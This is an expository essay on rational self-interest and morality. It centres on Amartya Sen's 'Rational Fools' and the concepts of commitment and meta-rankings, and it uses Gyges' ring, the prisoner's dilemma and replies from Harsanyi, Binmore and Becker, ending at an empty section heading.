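# Rational self-interest and morality: Sen's "Rational Fools" and whether the two can conflict

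## What "rational", "self-interested" and "right" mean in this dispute

In rational choice theory, the account of choice that economists use, a rational agent has consistent preferences and chooses the available option they most prefer. Many people have read the theory as advice to look after oneself, and some economists encouraged this reading. Francis Edgeworth, for example, assumed in his nineteenth-century models that self-interest alone moves every agent. In 1977 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied, in the essay "Rational Fools", that a person who fitted the economists' account "must be a bit of a fool". Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether acting rationally can conflict with acting morally, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by "rational".

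The question is far older than economics. In *The Republic*, Plato has Glaucon tell Socrates the story of Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. An earthquake opens the ground where Gyges is feeding his flock, and he climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He later discovers that he becomes invisible when he turns the ring's setting inward and visible again when he turns it back. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

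Glaucon then asks Socrates to imagine two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He argues that nobody would keep his hands off other people's goods if he could safely take what he liked, so the two men would behave alike. He adds that, on this view, they would be right to. Onlookers would think a man who had the ring and never did wrong "a most wretched idiot", though they would praise him to one another's faces for fear of suffering injustice themselves. The claim that everyone would give in to the ring is separate from the claim that they would be right to, because everyone might give in and be making a mistake.

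Glaucon does not hold this view himself. He wants Socrates to defend justice without mentioning its rewards, so he compares an unjust man who has a perfect reputation for honesty with a just man who is tortured because people think he is wicked. This rules out the common reply that honesty is in our interest because cheats get caught. In much of the rest of the dialogue, Socrates tries to show that the just person is still happier.

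### Consistency, self-interest and reasons

Whether Gyges acted rationally depends on what "rational" means. In economics, it first means having consistent preferences. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, sets out the standard conditions. A person's preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so that someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries also prefers cherries to strawberries. A rational person then chooses whatever they rank highest among the options they believe are available.

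The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose a person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and owns z. That person should be willing to pay a small fee to trade z for y, another to trade y for x, and a third to trade x for z. After all three trades, the person owns z again and has paid three fees.

None of these conditions specifies what a person should want. Hausman gives the example of Peter, who would rather eat mouse droppings than carrots. Under the theory, Peter's preference is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. Rationality in this sense is a standard for choice but not a moral one, and a person who falls short of it is foolish or self-defeating rather than evil. Gyges meets this standard if he preferred a stolen throne to an honest life with his flock, and a shepherd who preferred honesty and threw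 the ring away would meet it too.

Other writers use "rational" for the pursuit of one's own interests. Much of economic theory, as Osmani notes in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, assumes that agents have this goal. Philosophers call the corresponding view rational egoism, which holds that an act is rational exactly when it best serves the agent's own interests. A person's interests are whatever makes that person's life go well, including in later years, and they can differ from what the person prefers. Someone who wants to give a kidney to a stranger, and does so, acts on her own preference but may still end up worse off. Rational choice theory can count the donation as rational, whereas rational egoism counts it as irrational unless it somehow benefits her. Under rational egoism, whether Gyges acted rationally depends on whether his crime was good for him, which Socrates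 disputes.

Philosophers also use "rational" to mean responding correctly to the reasons one has. Fogal gives the examples that it is rational to look both ways before crossing the street and irrational to bet everything you have on a fair coin landing heads. The gambler's preferences may be perfectly consistent, but he ignores strong reasons he has against the bet. The definition covers only the reasons "one has" because people can be unaware of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) discusses Lois, whose fish contains salmonella. That fact is a decisive reason for her not to eat the fish, but she is unaware of it, so eating the fish does not make her irrational. Gyges, by contrast, knows that he is killing a man. If the king's life gives Gyges a reason not to kill him, then Gyges has that reason, and the open question is how it weighs against the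 benefits of taking the throne.

Some philosophers would reserve "rational" for coherence alone, and would speak of what a person "ought" to do, or has most reason to do, where others speak of responding to reasons. Fogal and Worsnip disagree, and in *Which Reasons?* they defend a deep distinction between two kinds of rationality, coherence and reasonableness. The choice of label matters little for the conflict with morality, as long as each argument uses "rational" in the same sense throughout.

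"Right" and "wrong" cause less trouble in the standard examples, because almost everyone agrees that murder, theft and breaking a fair promise are wrong. But how often morality conflicts with self-interest depends on how much morality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a widely shared view that moral demands are strictly impartial and often call for significant personal sacrifices. On this view, even buying an expensive dinner may be a case of conflict, since the money could have fed someone who was starving. Other philosophers think morality leaves people room for their own projects. On their view, conflicts are rarer and cases like the ring matter more.

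### Preference, utility and revealed preference

A preference is a person's comparison of two things that takes into account everything about them that matters to that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation. People also have preferences about many things they cannot choose, such as whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico.

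Utility is a number that represents how high an option ranks in a person's preferences. In Hausman's illustration, Jill lists options on lined paper, with those she prefers on higher rows and those she is indifferent between on the same row. She can number the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers, and those numbers are her utilities. To "maximize utility" is therefore just to choose an option that no other available option ranks above. If Jill chooses a banana, it makes no sense to say she chose it because it had more utility, since its utility only represents where she ranked it.

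"Utility" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. Nineteenth-century economists largely took it to be a quantity of pleasure that people acted to increase. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure such a quantity, and economists came to treat a person's ranking of options as basic instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retains a trace of the older use when it explains utility as a ranking of the "subjective welfare" that an agent derives from something. If utility means welfare, "rational people maximize utility" describes people who seek their own good, but if it means position in a ranking, the same sentence covers anyone who acts on consistent preferences, including a person who ranks the relief of strangers above every comfort of her own.

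In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without mental states and define a person's preferences by their choices, an approach called revealed preference. If Mimi picks x when she could have had y, she reveals that she ranks x at least as high as y. To be consistent, she must then never pick y alone from a set that also contains x. Samuelson showed that when choices satisfy a sufficiently strong condition of this kind, an economist can construct a complete and transitive ranking from them.

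Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, but she has only drunk a potion that simulates death, and he could still have eloped with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would have preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd.

Defining preferences by choices also makes morality hard to discuss, because it leaves out motives. Suppose Gyges had handed the ring to the king. An economist who relied on the choice alone would record that he preferred handing it over, whether he acted from duty, fear of the ring or hope of a reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when preferences are inferred from behavior this way, virtually anything a person does can count as utility maximization. Maximizing utility is then a weak standard, because nobody could fail to meet it. Sen made the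 related complaint that economists use one preference ranking to represent a person's interests, idea of what should be done and actual choices.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Gyges profits at other people's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, everybody ends up worse off by pursuing their own goals. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied this game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells it as the story of Tanya and Cinque, two bank robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is called cooperating, because it helps the accomplice, and confessing is called defecting.

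With higher numbers for better outcomes, and Tanya's payoff written first, a common version looks like this:

| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Tanya defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Cinque defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Either way, she does better to defect. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating, because it gives a player more whatever the other player does. Cinque faces the same numbers and can reason the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if they had both cooperated.

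Tanya can reach this conclusion from her own payoffs, without a theory of Cinque's character. Let q be the probability that Cinque cooperates, and suppose that Tanya's choice doesn't affect it. Cooperating brings her 3q on average, and defecting brings her 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. The difference is 1 + q, so defecting is better by at least one point however likely Cinque is to cooperate.

The loss arises because each player's defection harms the other more than it helps the defector. Starting from mutual cooperation, Tanya raises her payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, but when Cinque defects as well, hers drops from 5 to 1. Taking turns to exploit each other over repeated games would also leave them worse off than steady cooperation, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 and cooperation brings 3.

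This argument does not require selfish players, because the numbers are utilities and can represent any goals. Two doctors who care only about their own patients could face the same table when they compete for a scarce drug, and both groups of patients could end up worse off as a result.

The table also does not show whether defecting is wrong, and two robbers who keep quiet to escape justice are not acting virtuously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) recounts an example by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit that raises the moral question more sharply. Two soldiers man mortars in a mountain pass. If both stay, they stop the enemy but almost surely suffer injuries. If both flee, the enemy takes the pass and captures them. If only one stays, he dies holding off the advance while the other escapes. Fleeing dominates, but a soldier who flees while his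 comrade stays leaves him to die. A promise to stay does not change the reasoning if the soldiers care only about their own survival. The Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), argues that reason sometimes recommends breaking such a promise.

### Three ways to claim a conflict

A writer who announces that rationality conflicts with morality may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

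The most modest claim is that rational choice theory permits some wrong acts. The theory requires consistency but sets no aims, so a consistent murderer can satisfy it. No theorem of geometry forbids murder either, yet nobody thinks geometry conflicts with morality. The claim counts only against someone who thinks consistency is all there is to good judgment about how to act.

A stronger claim is that rational choice theory requires some wrong acts. If Gyges ranks the throne first and believes that he can have it, then according to the theory he would be irrational to choose anything else. The requirement, however, depends on his ranking. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent,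 and she could fix that either by picking up the cleaver or by giving up the murder. Economists normally take preferences as given, so they leave out the second remedy. Even so, the theory requires a wrong act only of people whose preferences already favor it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it requires defection from anyone whose preferences, all things considered, match the payoff table, but a person who cares enough about keeping her word may not have such preferences. Rational egoism goes further and requires wrongdoing of everyone, whatever they prefer, wherever wrongdoing best serves their interests.

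The remaining claim is that a person's reasons, taken together, favor some wrong acts. Facts about consistency cannot settle this. Darwall holds that Jo's incoherence gives her no reason to use the cleaver, so rational choice theory could require an act that her reasons do not support. A person's reasons could also favor an act that the theory rules out. Suppose a clerk ranks honesty above money and could embezzle without any risk. Under rational choice theory, she should leave the money alone. If rational egoists are right about what reasons there are, and the money would make her life go better, her reasons favor taking it. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, came to think that reason supports both self-interest and the general good. If so, her reasons may not add up to a single verdict.

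An argument can therefore succeed against one of these claims but not another. For example, proof that cheats do worse in life than honest people would undercut the egoist's case for cheating. It would not change what rational choice theory permits, because that theory does not require anyone to want their life to go well.

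## Sen's argument in "Rational Fools"

Sen (1977) begins *Rational Fools* with what Edgeworth called, in 1881, the first principle of economics, that self-interest alone moves every agent. But Edgeworth thought the typical man of his century was "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", someone who cares partly about himself and partly about everyone's happiness. Sen asks why Edgeworth built a theory on an assumption he believed was false, and why later economists kept it.

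Edgeworth assumed self-interest partly because he thought the assumption close to the truth in war and trade, the two activities he was studying. Sen replies that Edgeworth considered only two possibilities, that traders pursue their own good or that they pursue everyone's, and took egoism to be established once he had dismissed universal benevolence as unrealistic. But people also act for their families, friends, neighbors and social classes, and business people have ethical codes. A union member who stays on strike for her workmates, for example, is acting from neither egoism nor universal benevolence.

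### Why economists kept the egoist

The other part of the answer is that economists were asking whether selfish behavior could produce the general good, a question philosophers had argued about for more than a century. Edgeworth gave a precise answer for a simple case, in which traders start with some goods and exchange them purely for their own benefit. He showed that, under certain general assumptions, in every equilibrium of a competitive market, no change could make one person better off without making another worse off, nobody is worse off than they would be without trading, and no group could do better by trading only among themselves. Economists now call the set of such outcomes the "core" of the economy. Edgeworth also showed that as the number of traders of each kind grows without limit, the core shrinks toward the set of competitive equilibria.

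Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn gave a similar reason for studying selfish traders in their 1971 textbook on markets. They wrote that most people would expect chaos from an economy that runs on individual greed, so it is worth finding out whether it could be orderly instead. Sen accepts that the answer can be correct even if real people are not selfish. But he argues that economists who work on this question cannot drop the assumption that people are selfish, because the question is about selfish people. He also thinks the result guarantees rather little, since a person who brings almost nothing to the market may leave it just as poor and the outcome will still be in the core.

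### Egoism by definition

Revealed preference gave economists a quicker way to reach the same picture of people. If your choices define your preferences, and your utility is only a number for how high an option ranks in them, then you maximize your own utility whenever your choices are consistent. Sen points out that this is as true of "a raving altruist" or a militant who fights for her class as it is of an egoist.

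Sen calls this approach "definitional egoism". The economist attaches the words "own utility" to whatever the altruist chooses, which doesn't show that the altruist is secretly selfish. Borrowing terms from taxation, Sen says that Arrow and Hahn's defense amounts to avoidance of the issue, while revealed preference looks more like "a robust piece of evasion". Joseph Butler was already arguing against the same move in sermons he published in 1726, long before revealed preference theory.

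The theory has some content, since people could turn out to be inconsistent. But it is hard to test outside a laboratory. People like variety, so someone who eats fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday may have steady tastes, and when more time passes between two choices, an observer cannot tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory impossible to refute, some who thought it refutable but so far unrefuted, and some who thought it plainly false. Even a successful test would not show whether people are selfish, because a consistent person can have any degree of selfishness.

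Economists who study consumers usually relate a person's utility to her own basket of goods. Sen points out that they do so because her own basket, or her family's, is the only one she controls when she shops. She may still care about what other people consume.

Sen thinks the whole approach rests on the idea that we can learn about people's attitudes only by watching them choose. He remarks that economists are not alone in this, recalling an English literature examination at Calcutta University in which he had to compare Hermia and Helena, from *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, and say which he would choose. He thinks we can learn both less and more from choices than the theory assumes. We have other sources of information about how well someone's life is going, including what she says about it. Her choice may also be a compromise among several considerations, of which her own welfare is only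 one.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways a person can be concerned about others. If learning that someone is being tortured makes you sick, he calls your concern sympathy, because your own welfare depends on the other person's. If it leaves you feeling no worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls your concern commitment. Sen also counts being miserable at someone else's success as a negative form of sympathy.

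Sen says that behavior based on sympathy "is in an important sense egoistic", because a person who is pained by others' pain can relieve her own distress by helping them. Commitment, in its basic form, involves choosing an act that she believes will leave her with less welfare than some other act open to her. A man who buys a bad car by mistake harms his own interests, but this is not commitment because he didn't expect the purchase to leave him worse off.

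Sen then widens the definition to include acts that happen to be best for the person who performs them. For example, a woman might find a wallet full of money and return it. If keeping the money would have benefited her more than the guilt would have hurt her, she gave up some welfare by returning it, and her act fits the basic definition. If the guilt would have outweighed the money, returning the wallet was best for her. It may still be commitment, provided that she would also have returned it in some situation where doing so was not best for her. Sen admits that this is hard to establish, even for the person concerned, since people don't always know what they would do in different circumstances.

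Sen's most dramatic example comes from George Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*. Richard Dudgeon is ready to hang in place of another man, whose wife, Judith Anderson, assumes he is acting out of sympathy for her husband or love for her. Dudgeon firmly denies it, saying that he had no motive and no interest, but could not take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's into it.

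The distinction matters to economists because sympathy is easier for them to model than commitment. They can add sympathy to a model without rebuilding it by treating it as an externality, an effect of one person's situation on another's welfare. Some standard results about markets then fail, but the people in the model still choose whatever is best for them. Commitment removes that assumption, so we cannot infer what is good for Dudgeon from Dudgeon's choice.

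Sen thinks the word "preference" has hidden this difficulty. In ordinary speech, a person's preference can mean what is better for them, while in revealed preference theory it means whatever they choose. He says he would accept either usage, but not both at once. An economist who uses both can appear to have discovered that people always choose what is best for them, when he has only combined two definitions.

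### The two apples

Sen illustrates the contrast with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A says to boy B, "You choose." B immediately takes the large apple. A is upset and complains that this was grossly unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the small one, of course. B triumphantly points out that this is the apple A has got.

B's reply would be a good one if A had been moved by sympathy. In that case A would have taken the small apple because B's enjoyment of the large one mattered more to him than the extra fruit. A would then have lost nothing, since the apples were divided just as he would have divided them. Sen infers from A's anger that A's reason was probably not sympathy, and that he would have chosen the small apple out of commitment.

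The inference counts against one explanation, that A cared only about who ended up with which apple and was happiest when B had the large one. Other selfish explanations remain possible. A may have wanted credit for being generous, which B prevented by taking the large apple first. He may enjoy the act of giving, which differs from enjoying what other people have. He may also be lying about what he would have done.

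A's complaint that B was unfair suggests another reading, on which both boys knew a rule of good manners but only A would have kept it. *Sen's Apples* develops an account of this kind, in which one type of commitment is following social norms even when one benefits less by doing so. This makes sense of A's anger, because someone who would have followed a rule to his own disadvantage can reasonably resent a person who gains by breaking it. It also means that A cares about how the apples were divided as well as who got which one. Sen pursued this idea in later work on how a person's ranking can change with the options available.

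### Two meanings of "sympathy"

The apple story depends on what it means to act from sympathy, and Sen's essay is less clear about this than it looks. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds that Sen uses the word in two senses, which Peacock calls contemplative and active. Contemplative sympathy is only a feeling, as when you are happier to hear that a friend has recovered from an illness, although you did nothing to help. Active sympathy is conduct, as when you help your friend recover because you expect to be happier as a result. Peacock treats the feeling as more basic, since you cannot gain from a friend's recovery until you know about it.

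Sen says that uncertainty about future welfare does not affect the concept of sympathy, though it requires him to restate the definition of commitment in terms of expected welfare. This is true of sympathy felt about something that has already happened. But if your help has only a probability p of working, and you would gain an amount W from seeing your friend well, your expected gain from helping is p × W. Uncertainty therefore affects active sympathy much as it affects commitment.

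The distinction also narrows the claim that sympathy is egoistic. A feeling has no goal, so it cannot be selfish. On Peacock's reading, an action is based on sympathy only if it helps somebody, benefits the person who performs it, and would not have happened without the prospect of that benefit. A woman may be sickened by reports of torture and campaign against it because it is wrong. She feels sympathy, but she acts from commitment if she would have campaigned without the prospect of benefiting herself.

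Peacock also finds a gap in Sen's basic definition. A man might visit a lonely neighbor purely to cheer himself up, although he knows an evening at the theater would cheer him up more. He expects less welfare than he could have had, so the basic definition counts his visit as commitment, even though his only goal is to feel better. Peacock therefore defines commitment by the person's reason for acting instead of by the expected effect on her welfare. A committed act may then be good, bad or indifferent for the person who performs it, as long as she would have had sufficient reason to do it anyway.

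This repair makes the concept more coherent, but it also means nobody can identify commitment just by adding up gains and losses. Sen accepts this, and says that evidence for commitment must include introspection and discussion, not just observed choices.

### Public goods, voting and work

Dudgeon's walk to the gallows is unlike ordinary economic behavior, and Sen concedes that commitment plays little part in most shopping, where it may appear only in rare acts such as boycotting South African avocados. He expects it to matter more for goods whose benefits people share.

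Roads, parks, street lighting and defense are public goods, which one person can use without using them up for others. Suppose a town wants to build a park and proposes to charge residents according to how much they expect to benefit. Each resident can save money by understating the benefit. If enough of them do so, the town will abandon a park that was worth building. In the 1970s, economists designed payment schemes that make it in people's interest to tell the truth. Sen notes that these schemes restrict the strategies open to people, and that the payments redistribute income in ways nobody intended. His main objection, however, is to the assumption that people give whatever answer benefits them most. He imagines a world where they do. A stranger asks him the way to the railway station. He points to the post office instead, and asks the stranger to mail a letter for him on the way. The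 stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and check for anything valuable.

The joke shows that people do not always maximize their gains, but not how often they are honest when their answers affect their tax bill. Sen cites the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen, who argued that no society could function without norms of conduct, and that societies need them exactly where financial incentives are missing.

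Voting raises a similar problem. Economists had proved that no voting procedure that meets certain elementary requirements can guarantee that honest voting is always the most advantageous strategy. Sen doubts that voters think this way, though he does not dispute the proofs. In a large election, one vote has almost no chance of changing the result, so if voting takes any time or trouble, the expected gain is usually negative. Many people vote anyway. Sen suggests that they may want to record their true preference, and that if this wish reflects a commitment, their conduct does not fit the traditional economic picture. High turnout is hard to reconcile with the idea that people vote to change the result for their own benefit, but it does not prove commitment, since some voters may just enjoy taking part.

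Sen places most weight on the example of work. An employer cannot watch everyone all the time, and may be unable to design rewards and punishments that make full effort worthwhile for every worker. Businesses therefore rely on workers who do not calculate the return on each extra bit of effort. Sen was convinced that Britain's economic difficulties in the 1970s had a lot to do with motivation at work, and that economists had little to offer because they had neglected commitment. He gives no measurements to support this. He mentions China's Cultural Revolution as an extreme case. It sharply reduced the role of material incentives, and its leaders said that changing people's ideology would raise production.

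These examples do not show that commitment is admirable. Companies that collude to keep prices high may depend on mutual trust and a sense of obligation, at their customers' expense. Each side in a wage dispute may show solidarity only with its own members. Sen says that rejecting egoism does not "make human beings excessively noble".

### Rankings of rankings

If people act on their interests, loyalties and moral views, a theory that gives each person a single ranking of options leaves out most of these motives. John Harsanyi had already proposed two rankings per person, one for "ethical" and one for "subjective" preferences. Sen thinks two are still too few, because they leave no clear place for someone who gives up her own welfare for her neighborhood. The neighborhood's good is neither her private interest nor the impartial good of everyone.

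A person could rank a set of possible actions in different ways. Sen proposes a meta-ranking, which ranks these rankings, for instance from the morally best to the morally worst. He labels four of them with letters. M is the most moral ranking, C represents the person's actual choices, A ranks actions by her welfare with sympathy included, and B ranks them by her welfare with sympathy left out.

Suppose that Nora has a free evening and a sick uncle. She can visit him, phone him or go to the cinema, and her four rankings might look like this:

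| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: most moral | visit | phone | cinema |
| C: actual choices | phone | visit | cinema |
| A: welfare, with sympathy | phone | cinema | visit |
| B: welfare, without sympathy | cinema | phone | visit |

B puts the cinema first because it leaves out Nora's feelings for her uncle. A puts the phone call first because she would worry about him during the film. C differs from A only in placing a visit to her uncle above the cinema. If her phone were broken, Nora would visit him even though she would be happier, and so better off, at the cinema.

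Sen gives M, C, A, B as one possible moral order of the four. From a moral code that identified only M, Nora could learn that she falls short, but not that acting on C is better than acting on A. Sen argues that because real conduct is often a compromise, a morality should allow comparisons between rankings that are less than perfect. A meta-ranking can be incomplete, so it need not compare all of them.

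The same device can express wishes about one's own tastes, such as a smoker's wish that he did not enjoy smoking. It can also represent a political program or the interests of a class. Sen also describes how to use it to measure how strongly a person's welfare depends on one thing rather than another. You would ask her which of several false rankings comes closest to her true welfare ranking, much as the police ask a witness which picture looks most like the suspect. If swapping the cinema and the visit makes a ranking much less accurate, and swapping the phone call and the cinema makes it only slightly less so, then the first pair must be further apart in her welfare. An economist who only observes choices cannot get any of this information, since choices reveal C at most.

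Sen rightly calls meta-rankings a structure, not a theory. We can use them to say that Nora thinks C better than A, but not to explain why she acts on C or how she should decide when her moral views and her welfare conflict.

### Acting as if one had other preferences

Sen had first applied rankings of rankings to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (Sen 1974), he compared the preferences that produce the dilemma with two others that he thought a moral person might have. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets out the three orderings using C for cooperating and D for defecting, with the player's own action first, so DC means "I defect and you cooperate".

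| Preferences | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | DC | CC | DD | CD |
| Assurance game | CC | DC | DD | CD |
| Other-regarding | CC | CD | DC | DD |

An example from Schmidt and van der Veen's *Rationaliteit en moraal* (1976) can show what the letters mean. A village has two shops, each of which can open for 40 or 55 hours a week. If both keep the same hours, each gets half the trade. If one opens longer, it gets 60 percent. Both owners care first about market share and then about having a short week. Each would therefore most like to open longer than the other (DC), then to share the trade with short hours (CC), then to share it with long hours (DD), and last to work short hours and lose customers (CD). Opening for 55 hours is better for each owner whatever the other does, so both do it. Each then gets the same half of the trade as if both had opened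 for 40 hours, but works 15 more hours a week.

If both owners act as if they had other-regarding preferences, each cooperates whatever the other does, because those preferences rank CC above DC and CD above DD. Both close after 40 hours, and the outcome is CC. Their real preferences rank CC second and DD third, but acting on them led to DD. Both owners therefore do better by their real preferences when they act as if they cared less about their own market share.

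If both act as if they had assurance-game preferences, they can reach the same result, but only if each is confident enough that the other will close early. An owner with these preferences wants to close early if her rival does (CC ranks above DC) and to stay open if her rival does (DD ranks above CD). Suppose the four outcomes, from best to worst, have utilities 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let q be the probability that the rival closes early. Closing early then has an expected utility of 5q, and staying open has 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so closing early is better only when q is greater than one third. Other utilities in the same order could give a different threshold, but there would always be one.

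A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only her own action. As Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, the assurance game has one in which everyone cooperates and another in which everyone defects. Sen introduced the game in 1967, in a discussion of how much a society should save, with many players instead of two. In that version, cooperating is a player's best response only if all the others cooperate, so she does better to defect if she expects even one of them to defect.

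Sen thought that the players could get their assurance from knowing one another's preferences and knowing that everyone is rational. Macintosh argues that this is not enough if the owners choose in secret, because each knows only that the other will close early if she expects her rival to close early, which gives neither a reason to do so. Public choices remove the problem, because once one owner has visibly closed after 40 hours, a rival with assurance-game preferences gets her best outcome by doing the same.

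Other-regarding preferences require no assurance, but adopting them carries a different risk. If one owner acts on them and the other does not, the considerate owner loses a fifth of her customers and gets the worst outcome by her real preferences. Macintosh concludes that a player who starts with prisoner's dilemma preferences has no reason to adopt other-regarding ones by herself. Even if both owners have promised to act as if they cared, each still does better by opening late. Sen's result therefore shows that both players benefit if both behave this way, but not that either would benefit from starting.

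Sen's remedy was mainly social. According to Macintosh, he thought people should encourage one another to have moral preferences, or to act as if they had them, though it is unclear whether he thought reason requires anyone to change alone. The 1977 essay also suggests how individual players might think. People often cooperate in laboratory versions of the dilemma, and some game theorists had attributed this to a lack of sophistication. Sen replies that the players may be more sophisticated than the theory. They may ask what preferences they would like the other player to have, and consider acting on those preferences themselves.

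The philosopher John Watkins, who replied to Sen in the volume where the 1974 paper appeared, denied that self-interest requires the prisoners to defect. As Schmidt and van der Veen report his view, each player falls into an endless chain of reasoning about what the other expects, so there is "no determinate solution". This does not seem to answer the argument for defecting. A shopkeeper who ranks outcomes as these two do is better off with long hours whatever her rival decides, and she can see this without predicting his or her choice.

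### What the "rational fool" charge claims

Sen says that economists expect one preference ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, express her view of what should be done and describe what she actually chooses. If these differ, one ranking cannot represent them all. Sen calls economic man a fool, and "close to being a social moron", because he has no use for the differences. Such a man would give the same answer if asked what is good for him, what he thinks is right and what he is going to do.

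Sen's charge applies fully to an economist who takes choices as evidence of welfare, for example by concluding that unpaid overtime must be good for the nurse who works it. It applies much less to an economist who uses the ranking only to describe choices and makes no claim about why people make them or whether they benefit.

Sen argues that committed people can be as rational as anyone if rationality means consistency. If it means justifying every act by one's own interests, they will often fall short, but he thinks this definition is arbitrary. He breaks it down into three demands: to judge by consequences alone, to judge each act separately rather than judge rules, and to count only the consequences for oneself. A reasonable person could reject any of these. He quotes Sidgwick's observation that if we can ask why someone should give up her own happiness for the greater happiness of another,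 we can also ask the egoist why she should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future.

Sen's argument strongly supports the claim that rational choice theory permits some wrong acts, since the egoist, the altruist and the militant all pass the test of consistency. It gives only conditional support to the claim that the theory requires some wrong acts, because under the 1974 orderings the theory requires some players to defect and others to cooperate. Sen himself says such games reveal "a conflict between individual rationality and social optimality", which is not always a conflict with morality. For example, two shopkeepers who stay open late wear themselves out, but they may not wrong anybody.

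Sen gives no support to the claim that a person's reasons, taken together, sometimes favor acting wrongly. The usual argument for this claim assumes that only her own interests can give her reasons, and Sen rejects that assumption. But someone else could reject it and still think that a person's interests sometimes outweigh her duties, and "Rational Fools" contains no method for weighing one against the other.

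## The reply that moral concerns can be written into preferences

Defenders of rational choice theory can accept nearly everything Sen says about human motives and still reject his conclusion. The theory requires only that preferences be consistent, and people can have consistent preferences about torture, promises and the fate of strangers. If economists have assumed that people care only about their own consumption, they have made a bad assumption about tastes, which they can replace without changing the theory.

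Binmore (2009) argues in *Rational Decisions* that rationality covers only how a person chooses an action, given her preferences about the possible consequences and her beliefs about the state of the world. He takes this view from David Hume, who called reason "the slave of the passions" and said he could prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger without being irrational. Binmore thinks philosophers gain nothing by holding that reason also tells us what to want, since people who disagree about ethics would then disagree about which principles are rational. He prefers to follow logicians in adopting only principles that hardly anyone disputes.

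### Ethical preferences and wider tastes

Economists had accounted for moral views long before Sen wrote. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences, which guide her actual choices, from her ethical preferences, which she would have if she set aside her own position in society. To find her ethical preferences, she imagines having an equal chance of being anyone.

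Suppose a village of three people must choose between two irrigation schemes. The first would give them utilities of 9, 3 and 3, and the second would give each of them 6. The landowner who would get 9 may want the first. If he had an equal chance of being any of the three, he would expect 5 from the first and 6 from the second, so his ethical preference is for the second. Harsanyi argued that anyone whose impersonal preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk must rank societies by average utility. His argument works only if we can compare utilities between people, and a position in one person's ranking doesn't let us do that.

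Accepting Harsanyi's distinction means granting Sen's point that a person may need one ranking for what she chooses and another for what she thinks right. But only the first, her subjective preferences, guides her choices, and it can include moral concerns. If the landowner votes for the second scheme because it is fairer, his subjective preferences favor it too.

Gary Becker, who applied economic models to crime, prejudice and family life, went further in widening the range of tastes that economists consider. His Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker 1992), describes the economic approach as a method that assumes no particular motives. He says people "maximize welfare as they conceive it", whether they are selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful or masochistic. His models of discrimination include customers and workers who will give up money to avoid people of another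 race. He began to think about crime in the 1960s, when he was late for a student's examination and worked out that it paid to park illegally and risk a ticket. But he adds that many people do not commit crimes even when crime would be profitable and nobody could catch them, so he does not expect everyone to use the ring of Gyges as Gyges did.

Becker's phrase about welfare has the ambiguity that Sen complained of. It fits a father who is happier when his children do well, but it fits Richard Dudgeon only if "welfare" means whatever a person ranks highest, and welfare in that sense has nothing to do with how well his life goes.

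Becker also describes honest people as "constrained" by morality, as if theft were missing from their list of options. An economist can instead treat honesty as a preference without assuming that every honest person would steal for enough money. For a clerk who would never embezzle any sum, the economist can give every honest option a utility between 2 and 3 and every dishonest option a utility between 0 and 1, with more money giving higher utility within each range. The clerk then still wants more money, but no amount makes up for stealing.

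### Preference as a ranking by everything relevant

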